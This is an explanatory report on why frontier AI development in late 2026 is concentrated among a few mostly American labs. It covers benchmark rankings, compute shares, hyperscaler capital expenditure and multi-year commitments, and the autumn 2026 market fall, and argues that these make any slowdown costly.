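# Why frontier AI is built by a few US companies, and why they find it hard to slow down

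## The companies that build the most capable AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models. In December 2026, the American labs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) offer the best models on the market. They compete with two other American companies, Meta and SpaceXAI, and with several Chinese developers, the best known of which are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z AI.

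The small number of companies on that list affects whether AI development could go more slowly, a question people raise both inside and outside the industry. In a unilateral slowdown, one developer or country slows down without a commitment from its rivals to do the same. In a coordinated slowdown, several slow down under a shared agreement or rule. The high cost of staying in the field keeps it small and makes it hard for any company to pause, even though coordinating three to ten companies would require few people to agree. A developer that pauses also uses up its lead over the next developer, which is usually measured in months.

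### How a company builds one

Most frontier models are large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from early 2026, has a trillion parameters.

Building a model starts with pretraining, which is usually the stage that takes the most computing. The network reads a passage of text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation slightly more likely. After trillions of predictions, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user wants. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, which means setting the model tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a broken program, and strengthening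 whatever behaviour led to success. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a typical recipe for a new release: a larger base model than the previous version had, then a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete.

The developer then tests the model and sells access to it. Running a finished model for users is called inference, and its cost grows with every customer. Some developers instead publish the model's parameters, so anyone can download and run it. These are called open-weight models. Labs also use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If that work needs less and less human effort, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

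All of these stages use compute, or computing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Because chips differ in speed, the research group Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because how useful a chip is in practice depends on the job.

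### The ranking in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their makers, combines nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the score. Since version 5 (27 October 2026), 60% of the score has come from tests with private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the tests.

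Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62, since Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra, which had 57. Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61. It was Google DeepMind's fourth release in seven weeks, as the title of Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) suggests. Scores drop a long way after these three, and Meta's Muse Wonder has 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

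| Developer | Model | Score on version 5 | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | November 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | November 2026 |
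| Z AI (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | October 2026 |

SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI and now owned by his rocket company SpaceX, is harder to rank. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put its model level with OpenAI's best at 61 points, behind only Anthropic. But that was on an older, easier version of the index, and scores from different versions cannot be compared. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 61 points in August and 47 on version 4.3, the September revision, though the model had not changed. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in late September. By the company's own figures, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on three of seven tests and lost on the other four, and Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1.

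Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 on version 4.3, when the leaders had 53. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's main contender, is far lower. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* lists Mistral Large 3 at 9, though Mistral has since released a successor. Amazon also trains models, but it is not among the sixteen developers whose 27 models Artificial Analysis plots beside Fable 5.2.

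A single index is weak evidence of who is first, because the order within the leading group depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the November models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but described it as bad at software engineering, and found Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. The gap between the leading group and everyone else is much larger than any disagreement about the order within it.

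### How concentrated the field is

In mid-November 2026, models from three companies had the five highest scores on the index. Three weeks earlier, the top five had all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's best model was sixth with a score of 50.

Compute is less lopsided, at least among the big American developers. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much each of five labs was using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

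| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because outsiders have to infer most of this from electricity use and spending. They are widest for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between an AI lab and many other uses.

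The medians for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the labs were using at most around two fifths of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs dont use most AI compute* likewise concluded that most of the world's AI chips are used for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

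Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Hyperscalers are companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* found that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute that chipmakers have sold since 2022.

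The United States has most of the frontier AI compute, mainly because all five hyperscalers are American. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note by the Japanese bank MUFG based on Epoch AI's data, puts the US share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at less than 5%. China's true share may be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China.

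Revenue and use are the weakest of the measures, because Google and Meta publish no hard figures for what they earn from AI. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Anthropic sells largely to businesses. *Frontier labs dont use most AI compute yet* (2026), clawdbytes' machine-written digest of an Epoch AI article, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These figures are secondhand, and no equally recent figures cover all the labs, so they can't responsibly be used to calculate market share.

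### Why the field is so small

AI models improve predictably as their developers add computing power and data, an empirical pattern known as the scaling laws. Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute again, so the amount added grows with every step. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, holds that most past gains in AI came simply from using more compute. Anthropic wrote it to argue for keeping chips away from Chinese rivals, so it had a reason to stress the importance of chips. But the spending of Anthropic's competitors suggests that they believe the same thing about compute.

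OpenAI has disclosed the most about its growth. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power rose even faster, about seventeenfold in those two years by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

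How much of that goes into a single model? Labs do not publish the price of a training run, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough ceiling. A third of $50 billion puts OpenAI's 2025 compute budget near $17 billion. About half of its compute that year went to research and training, and the other half to serving users, so research and training cost something like $8 billion. In 2024 most of the research share went to experiments and not to the final training runs. If that was still so in 2025, all of OpenAI's final runs for the year came to less than about $4 billion together. (This treats a chip-hour as costing the same whatever it is for, which is only approximately true.)

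The final training run is the smaller part of what a newcomer has to pay for. Before a lab can commit months of chip time to one large model, it has to train many smaller ones, most of which it discards, to find out which designs and data work. A company with only enough money for the large run would be risking all of it on an untested design and untested data.

Besides money, labs need chips, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia holds more than 80% of the market for AI chips, according to MUFG. It designs the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few firms can produce in volume. A new lab can't avoid relying on these suppliers by building its own factories. China's government has spent tens of billions of dollars trying, and Anthropic's essay cites an analysis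 in which Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, produces just 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips or the machines that make them to other countries, account for part of that gap.

Developers also need data centres and power to run their chips. The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips draw more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. A lab growing at OpenAI's pace needs more than one additional gigawatt within a year, along with the buildings, cooling and grid connection. The hyperscalers were building data centres long before the current boom, and renting from them is the only quick way for most developers to get this capacity.

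People often cite scarce talent as another reason. Few researchers have ever run a training job on hundreds of thousands of chips, and companies compete hard for those who have. It is difficult to say how much this explains. Anthropic describes the researchers in Chinese labs as world-class and attributes their lag to a shortage of compute, which suggests that talent is not enough without chips. But Meta had nearly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not far short of Anthropic, and a year later its best model is about 20 points behind Anthropic's. Something besides hardware must explain that gap, most likely skill, accumulated know-how and decisions about what to build. A company seems to need a lot of compute to compete, but having the most doesn't guarantee the best model, since the current leader was third in compute at the end of 2025.

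Revenue strengthens the labs that already lead. A lab with a leading model can sell access to it, and the sales help pay for the next one. Anthropic's essay lists this revenue among the American advantages, alongside better access to financing, and says that Chinese labs have neither the revenue nor the capital to match it. A lab that falls behind loses some of this funding. Google and Meta can cover a bad year from advertising profits, which AI has helped increase. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to draw on, and depend on customers and investors who expect the next model to be better than the last.

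The labs have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only while there is other capacity for them to take over. Epoch AI points out that continued scaling would eventually require the whole build-out to speed up, and capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Who depends on whom

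The two labs at the top of the index own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft also holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, so some of the money these companies invest in the labs comes back to them as rent.

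Google competes with Anthropic through Gemini, but it also hosts Anthropic's models and owns part of the company. It depends less on Nvidia than anyone else because about three quarters of its compute runs on its own chips, called TPUs. The other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia, although Amazon also has its own chip, Trainium. Anthropic has planned to buy a large number of TPUs for itself, which would make it less dependent on rented compute but not on Google.

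Before SpaceX took it over, xAI (now SpaceXAI) was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX has since begun renting some of that capacity to other companies, including its rivals Anthropic and Google, so it now earns money from their growth. Meta owns an enormous amount of compute but still rents more from Google and CoreWeave.

Further up the supply chain, there are fewer companies and fewer alternatives. Every leading lab needs TSMC, whether it uses Nvidia's chips or Google's, and TSMC needs ASML's machines. Neither TSMC nor ASML trains frontier models. A government that wanted to slow all the labs at once would have fewer companies to deal with if it regulated these suppliers instead of the labs, and export controls against China already work this way.

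These ties commit a lab to growing. Cloud providers build data centres based on what labs have promised to spend, and a lab that stopped training for six months would still owe that money. The providers also want the chips they have bought to be in use. A lab thinking about slowing down has to consider its suppliers and shareholders as well as its competitors, and in several cases these are the same companies.

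### Evidence that the concentration may not last

Positions on the index change within weeks. At the start of September 2026, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth, behind one from Meta, and that the flagship Google had promised was months late. Eleven weeks later Google was third and Meta was far behind. SpaceXAI fell from the frontier to an uncertain place below it in about the same time. These changes show that no lead among the large companies is safe, which is part of why they hurry. The changes are weaker evidence against concentration, because nearly all the companies trading places were among the five biggest American users of compute.

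Open-weight models are the stronger case. In spring 2025, the best of them scored about 13 points below the best proprietary model. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the gap at three to six points. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. Based on that trend, one would have expected the gap to close by the end of the year.

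The index then moved to version 5, on which the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 12 points, compared with three on version 4.3. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights, and the best model available to download was 26 points behind. The older tests may have overstated the open models' abilities, either because test questions had leaked into training data or because the leading models had run out of room to score higher. Alternatively, version 5 may give more weight to what open models do worst. The gap was widest on agentic science tasks and very hard exam questions, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Both explanations are probably partly true, and under either one the near-parity of the summer was more limited than it looked. Anthropic observes in its essay that Chinese labs have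 begun to keep their best models to themselves, so the supply of open models could also dry up.

Cheaper methods have lowered the price of using AI more than the cost of building the most capable models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, highlighted a DeepSeek model that scored 50 on the summer version of the index for about three cents per task, while the models above it cost between 40 cents and three dollars. He also passed on an unverified report that Moonshot spent only $4.6 million to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Even if the figure is right, such figures normally cover only the final training run and leave out experiments, salaries and failures, which make up most of a frontier lab's costs. Followers can also save money through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, but they depend on another lab to build that better model first.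 Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distillation on a large scale.

The large labs also use efficient methods. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched the company's previous flagship at about 15% of the cost per task. When a technique makes training cheaper for everyone, the developer with the most chips can still do the most with it.

There are many new entrants. The chart lists sixteen developers, including the young American companies Reflection and Thinking Machines, as well as Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. Most of the new entrants score well below the top; a small open model that Thinking Machines released in November scored 20. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, was the only newcomer of recent years to catch up with OpenAI. It did so by building its own data centres, with the backing of Musk, one of the world's richest men.

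## AI spending in 2026 compared with national economies

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expect their combined capital expenditure to be $720–740 billion in 2026. That is more than Sweden or Israel produces in a year, and about 2.4% of what the United States produces, though comparing companies with countries makes the companies look bigger than they are. The contracts they have signed for later years matter at least as much to whether they can slow down as this year's spending does. Together with Oracle's, those contracts total more than $3 trillion.

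### What the four companies are spending

Large US companies tell investors how much capital expenditure they expect in the year, and they update this guidance every quarter. The investor and newsletter writer Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the guidance for 2026 at three points in the year:

| Company | Start of 2026 | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
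| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

The spending plans grew by about $80 billion in the first half of the year and then barely changed. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed the company's October cut to outside suppliers delivering some capacity late, and told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

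In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. In all of 2024, the four together spent about $250 billion.

Alphabet's accounts support its part of the total. In its report for the quarter to 30 June, Alphabet (2026) put capital expenditure for the first half of the year at $80.6 billion. Adding the third quarter gives $132 billion, so the company has to spend at least $63 billion in the last three months to reach the bottom of its range. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capital expenditure was 40% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter, up from 23% a year earlier, and 121% of the cash its operations generated. Alphabet covered the difference by borrowing and issuing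 new shares.

The October total may turn out too low. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter if the October total is right. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft need $160–180 billion of that to meet their guidance. That would leave Amazon only about $43 billion, little more than half of what it spent in the third quarter. Amazon's remainder is this small at least partly because Fitzgerald counts its finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), whereas Amazon's guidance covers only cash.

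### How the total compares with GDP

At the start of the year, when planned spending was about $630 billion, Fortune compared it with the annual GDP of Sweden and Israel. The table repeats the comparison with $730 billion, the midpoint of the October guidance. The GDP figures are the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, published in October 2025.

| Country | GDP in 2025 | $730 billion as a share of GDP |
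|---|---|---|
| Israel | $611 billion | 120% |
| Sweden | $662 billion | 110% |
| Belgium | $717 billion | 102% |
| Poland | $1,040 billion | 70% |
| United States | $30,600 billion | 2.4% |

Another year of growth, or a change in the exchange rate with the dollar, would shift these percentages by several points. That could easily move Belgium to the other side of 100%, but the overall comparison would still hold.

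The bigger problem with comparing capital expenditure to GDP is that they measure different things. GDP measures value added, which is what a country's producers sell minus what they buy from other producers. A bakery, for example, adds the price of its bread minus the cost of its flour and energy. Capital expenditure measures the full price of what a company buys. When Microsoft buys a server, the price includes the work of Nvidia, TSMC and the companies that supplied the memory, casing and cables, all of which has already been counted in some country's GDP. A company whose capital expenditure matches Sweden's GDP is therefore a good deal smaller, economically, than Sweden.

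The 2.4% is a fair measure of how large the spending is relative to the US economy, but a poor measure of how much it adds to US GDP, because much of the equipment is imported and some of the data centres are outside the United States. In the national accounts, statisticians count an imported server as investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying it adds nothing to GDP directly. Alphabet told analysts that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. If the other three companies divide their spending in a similar way, around $475 billion of the total pays for equipment, much of it made in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia.

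The total also includes spending that isn't for AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, but Amazon also has to pay for warehouses and a delivery network. AWS itself does plenty of ordinary computing, such as running companies' websites and databases. But the total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and every company in China. Epoch AI estimates that the whole world spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI, which suggests that the total leaves out more AI spending than it includes in non-AI spending.

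### Fairer yardsticks

Capital expenditure is investment, so it makes more sense to compare it with what countries invest. France and Britain each put roughly $700 billion a year into fixed investment, which covers all the houses, roads, factories, machines and software bought by their households, companies and governments. Four American companies now spend about as much as either country. Their spending equals about a ninth of fixed investment in the United States, which is a little over a fifth of the country's GDP. This comparison still includes imports, but both sides of it measure purchases.

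The US federal government spends around $200 billion a year on research and development, including defence, and Amazon's capital expenditure alone is higher than that. However, most of what Amazon buys will serve paying customers, and only a small part will be used for experiments.

The Apollo Moon programme cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or somewhat more than $300 billion in today's money. The four companies will spend more than twice that this year. Apollo took about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, and the four companies' spending this year is about six times that share. At the peak of Britain's railway boom in 1847, railway construction took roughly 7% of national income, about three times what the four companies now spend as a share of US GDP.

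Trains still run on many of the lines that Victorian companies laid, but Alphabet expects its servers to be useful for six years. If a company stopped buying chips, much of its computing power would become obsolete within a few years, even if no rival moved ahead. Part of each year's spending already goes on replacing old equipment, and that part will grow as the machines bought in 2025 and 2026 age.

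### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend and earn

The $730 billion is spending by four companies, though people often attribute it to the frontier labs. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to two of these companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic are separate and have far smaller budgets. OpenAI plans to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about 7% of the four companies' capital expenditure and close to the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research. Most of OpenAI's compute spending is rent, so adding it to the hyperscalers' spending would count the same chips twice, once when Microsoft buys them and again when OpenAI pays to use them.

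The labs' revenue is also small compared with spending on construction. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's reportedly reached $30 billion a few months later. Both have been growing very fast, but customers would have to pay several times as much to justify what the hyperscalers are building.

Some of those customers have already committed to future purchases. A cloud provider's backlog is the value of the orders it has accepted but not yet fulfilled. Microsoft's had doubled to about $625 billion by early 2026, an increase Fortune credited to OpenAI. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's at $567.7 billion in September. Hyperscalers rely on such orders when they sign contracts for land, chips and power years ahead, and they would still have to pay if a lab bought less.

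Investors can put similar pressure on the labs. In its June filing, Alphabet reported $20 billion of future funding for an unnamed private company if the company meets operational and financial milestones through 2030. A developer with such a deal could lose funding if it grew more slowly, even if it kept its customers.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach a combined $1 trillion that year, 37% more than in 2026, unless the industry seriously slows its own pace.

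The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects the same four companies to spend $5.3 trillion by the end of 2030, investingLive reported, and the whole industry to spend $7.6 trillion over five years on data centres, power and computing. The four companies' $5.3 trillion is about a quarter of what Japan produces in five years, which is more than $21 trillion. investingLive said the $5.3 trillion is larger than Japan's GDP, but that compares several years of spending with one year of output.

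Goldman's total also implies that growth will soon slow. If it covers 2026 to 2030, and the companies spend $730 billion this year and $1 trillion next year, that leaves about $3.6 trillion for the last three years, or $1.2 trillion a year. That would be close to a plateau, after spending roughly doubled in 2026. Goldman may be too cautious, since it had to raise its earlier estimates sharply to reach this one.

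All such forecasts depend on customer demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the company's plans by predicting that AWS would grow by more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028 and could have a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. If those sales do not come, Amazon can revise its guidance without paying anyone, but it will find it harder to get out of the contracts it has signed.

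### What the companies have already promised to buy

The two main kinds of commitment are uncommenced leases and purchase commitments. A lease on a data centre that is still under construction is uncommenced. The company discloses the future payments in the notes to its accounts, and records a liability on its balance sheet only when the building is ready to use. Purchase commitments are agreements to buy chips, servers, electricity or construction work, which the company pays for as the supplier delivers.

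At the end of October, a news report put the total AI spending commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle above $3 trillion. 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese version of the story, divides this into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet has the most, over $1 trillion, which is nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has over $800 billion, slightly less than half of it in data-centre leases that run for up to 30 years. The figures come from the companies' latest financial reports, which in Microsoft's case is the annual report to the end of June.

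Alphabet's reports support the largest of these figures. Rijo found in the company's quarterly filing that in September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started. Three months earlier the figures were $811.0 billion and $85.2 billion.

Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) breaks down the leases by company, using filings available in early August. Microsoft had $329 billion of leases that had not yet started, Meta $279 billion, Oracle $260 billion, Amazon $137 billion and Alphabet $85 billion. Meta had signed another $68 billion of leases in July.

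The total's recent growth is harder to measure. In July the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion for the same five companies, so the October figure is almost double. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, rebuilt Nikkei's sum from the filings and found it correct but partly out of date, because its figure for Microsoft's purchase commitments was from June 2025. Alphabet's next report alone raised the total to $2.14 trillion. Some of the increase between July and October therefore comes from older contracts that were missing from the July count. The longer-term growth is clearer. Leung puts the total for 2022 at $206 billion, and the credit rating agency Moody's, which also counts guarantees, found an increase from $350 billion in 2023 to $2.8 trillion this September, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026).

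The companies publish these sums, and most are payments for things that suppliers have yet to deliver, so critics are wrong to call them hidden debt. The sums also include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's content licences, Meta's consumer devices, and Amazon's warehouses and aircraft. Leung found only about $430 billion of borrowing at the five companies.

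Some of the contracts in the $3 trillion run for decades and others for months, so the total can't be divided evenly over a few years. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that even people who study the filings are not entirely sure of the timetable. Of Alphabet's $811 billion of purchase commitments in June, $200.7 billion was short-term, meaning due within about a year. Its entire capital expenditure for 2026 will be about the same amount. The categories do not match exactly, since the commitments also include energy and the chips Alphabet sells to others, but the company had evidently contracted for something like a year's spending in advance. It would still have owed most of that money if its managers had decided in June to stop expanding.

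Other companies depend on the promises too. Axios reports that suppliers and data-centre developers borrow against a hyperscaler's lease or purchase commitment and build before the hyperscaler has paid anything. If the hyperscaler cancels, a developer can be left with a loan and no tenant, and its lenders can lose money.

### Which commitments the companies could cancel or delay

Leases are the hardest commitments to exit. Alphabet's leases that have not yet started are non-cancellable and last between one and 26 years, and Oracle's generally run for 15 to 19 years. A tenant that no longer needs a building has to keep paying or find someone to take it over. If Oracle spread its $260 billion in lease commitments evenly over those terms, it would owe roughly $14 billion to $17 billion a year. It has warned investors that its leases may outlast its customers' contracts. OpenAI is one of its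 main customers for AI compute, so a slowdown at OpenAI could leave Oracle paying for empty buildings.

Some tenants have negotiated the right to leave early. Meta's lease on Hyperion, a huge data centre under construction in Louisiana, starts in 2029 and lasts only four years, with options to extend it to twenty. In return, Meta promised to compensate the project's bondholders for any shortfall if it leaves early, according to 董's *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal analysis. The amount Meta would owe depends on what the data centre is worth at the time. It would owe the most if demand for compute had collapsed, which is also when it would be most likely to want to leave.

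Power contracts are often take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less. Stopping a training run saves money on such a contract only if consumption would otherwise have exceeded the minimum.

Orders for chips and servers are probably the easiest to postpone. Leung notes that the disclosed totals include open purchase orders, contracts the buyer can cancel for a fee, and payments due only when the supplier delivers or reaches a milestone. Alphabet likewise says its obligations may change with delivery times. Microsoft's late capacity moved about $5 billion out of 2026 without any change in the company's plans. But a buyer that gives up its place in the queue for scarce chips may wait a long time to get it back, which could cost more than the cancellation fee.

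Alphabet has also guaranteed payments on other companies' data centres and power equipment, up to $98.5 billion as of September. It can end some of these guarantees with a termination payment, under certain conditions or after a set period. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can use the building or sublet it.

In all these cases, the loss depends heavily on whether someone else wants the capacity. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune that even a company that built too much would find plenty of buyers. He is probably right if only one company slows down. But the most likely buyers are other AI developers, or cloud providers that serve them, so the company would recover its money by helping its rivals go faster.

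Subletting data centres would be much less useful in a coordinated slowdown. If several large developers tried it in the same months, rents would fall, and each would have to cover more of its own contract costs. The companies would then have a financial reason to oppose the slowdown agreement, or to ask governments to share the losses.

The contracts are a much bigger obstacle to an agreement that halts construction than to one that limits the training of more capable models. The chips that train new models can also run existing ones for paying customers, so as long as demand exceeds supply, capacity that a lab frees by training less will not stay idle for long. A limit on training would still carry some financial risk, because the hyperscalers signed these contracts expecting revenue to keep growing quickly, and nobody knows how much of that growth depends on each new model being better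 than the last.

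## The autumn 2026 market fall and the economy's dependence on AI investment

In October and November 2026, lenders grew warier of AI projects and the shares of several large AI companies fell sharply, but the hyperscalers hardly changed their spending plans. The episode is a partial test of the common argument that slowing AI down would hurt the US economy too much. President Trump made a version of this argument in a November 2025 post quoted by Gizmodo. He called AI investment a "Growth Engine" and said state regulation was threatening to undermine it.

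### What happened in October and November

Lending shrank before share prices fell. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported on 16 October that banks were cutting back to avoid having too much money in one industry, and that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had confirmed his bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus had slid into "stressed territory". Firmus, an AI cloud company that Nvidia backs, shelved a stock-market listing that it had hoped would value it at more than $30 billion.

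The lenders doubted that AI would earn enough to repay them. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue in that time. That comparison overstates the shortfall, because data centres that open in 2029 will have most of their earning years after 2030. *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) summarises a broader argument by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that computing costs more to produce than it is worth to its users, and that AI had brought no financial payoff to US companies outside the big technology firms. Anthropic's results are evidence against these doubts, since its revenue grew by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third.

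Neoclouds, which rent out AI chips and rely on borrowed money, suffered most. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 30% in the first three and a half weeks of October, and the yield on its debt passed 15%. By 24 October, using credit default swaps to insure $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default cost about $1.1 million a year. The same cover for Meta cost only about $115,000, even after reaching a record high that week.

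Share prices then fell at the largest companies too. Alphabet's shares lost about 12% on 29 October, their worst day ever, after its quarterly report showed that it was still spending more cash than it took in. By 8 November, hyperscaler shares were 27% below their peak, according to *After the Bubble Bursts* (Krugman, 2026).

Nvidia's shares fell in November for a different reason. On 12 November the company announced that its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The shares opened 13% lower, bringing the company's loss of market value that week to about $800 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). Technology shares rebounded the same day, as The New Indian Express' *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026) reported. Five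 days later the company announced earnings above forecasts and the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). On 23 November Nvidia reinstated him by a unanimous board vote. The board's independent directors are continuing their investigation. These swings show how much wealth depends on confidence in one company, though they are weak evidence about demand for AI.

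Through all of this, the biggest spenders carried on. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reported on 30 October that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were pressing ahead with their plans and that Microsoft had said its capital spending would accelerate. AI companies could also still raise money. That week SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by issuing shares. SpaceX and Microsoft together borrowed nearly three times as much as all AI companies had in September.

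### How much of US growth comes from AI

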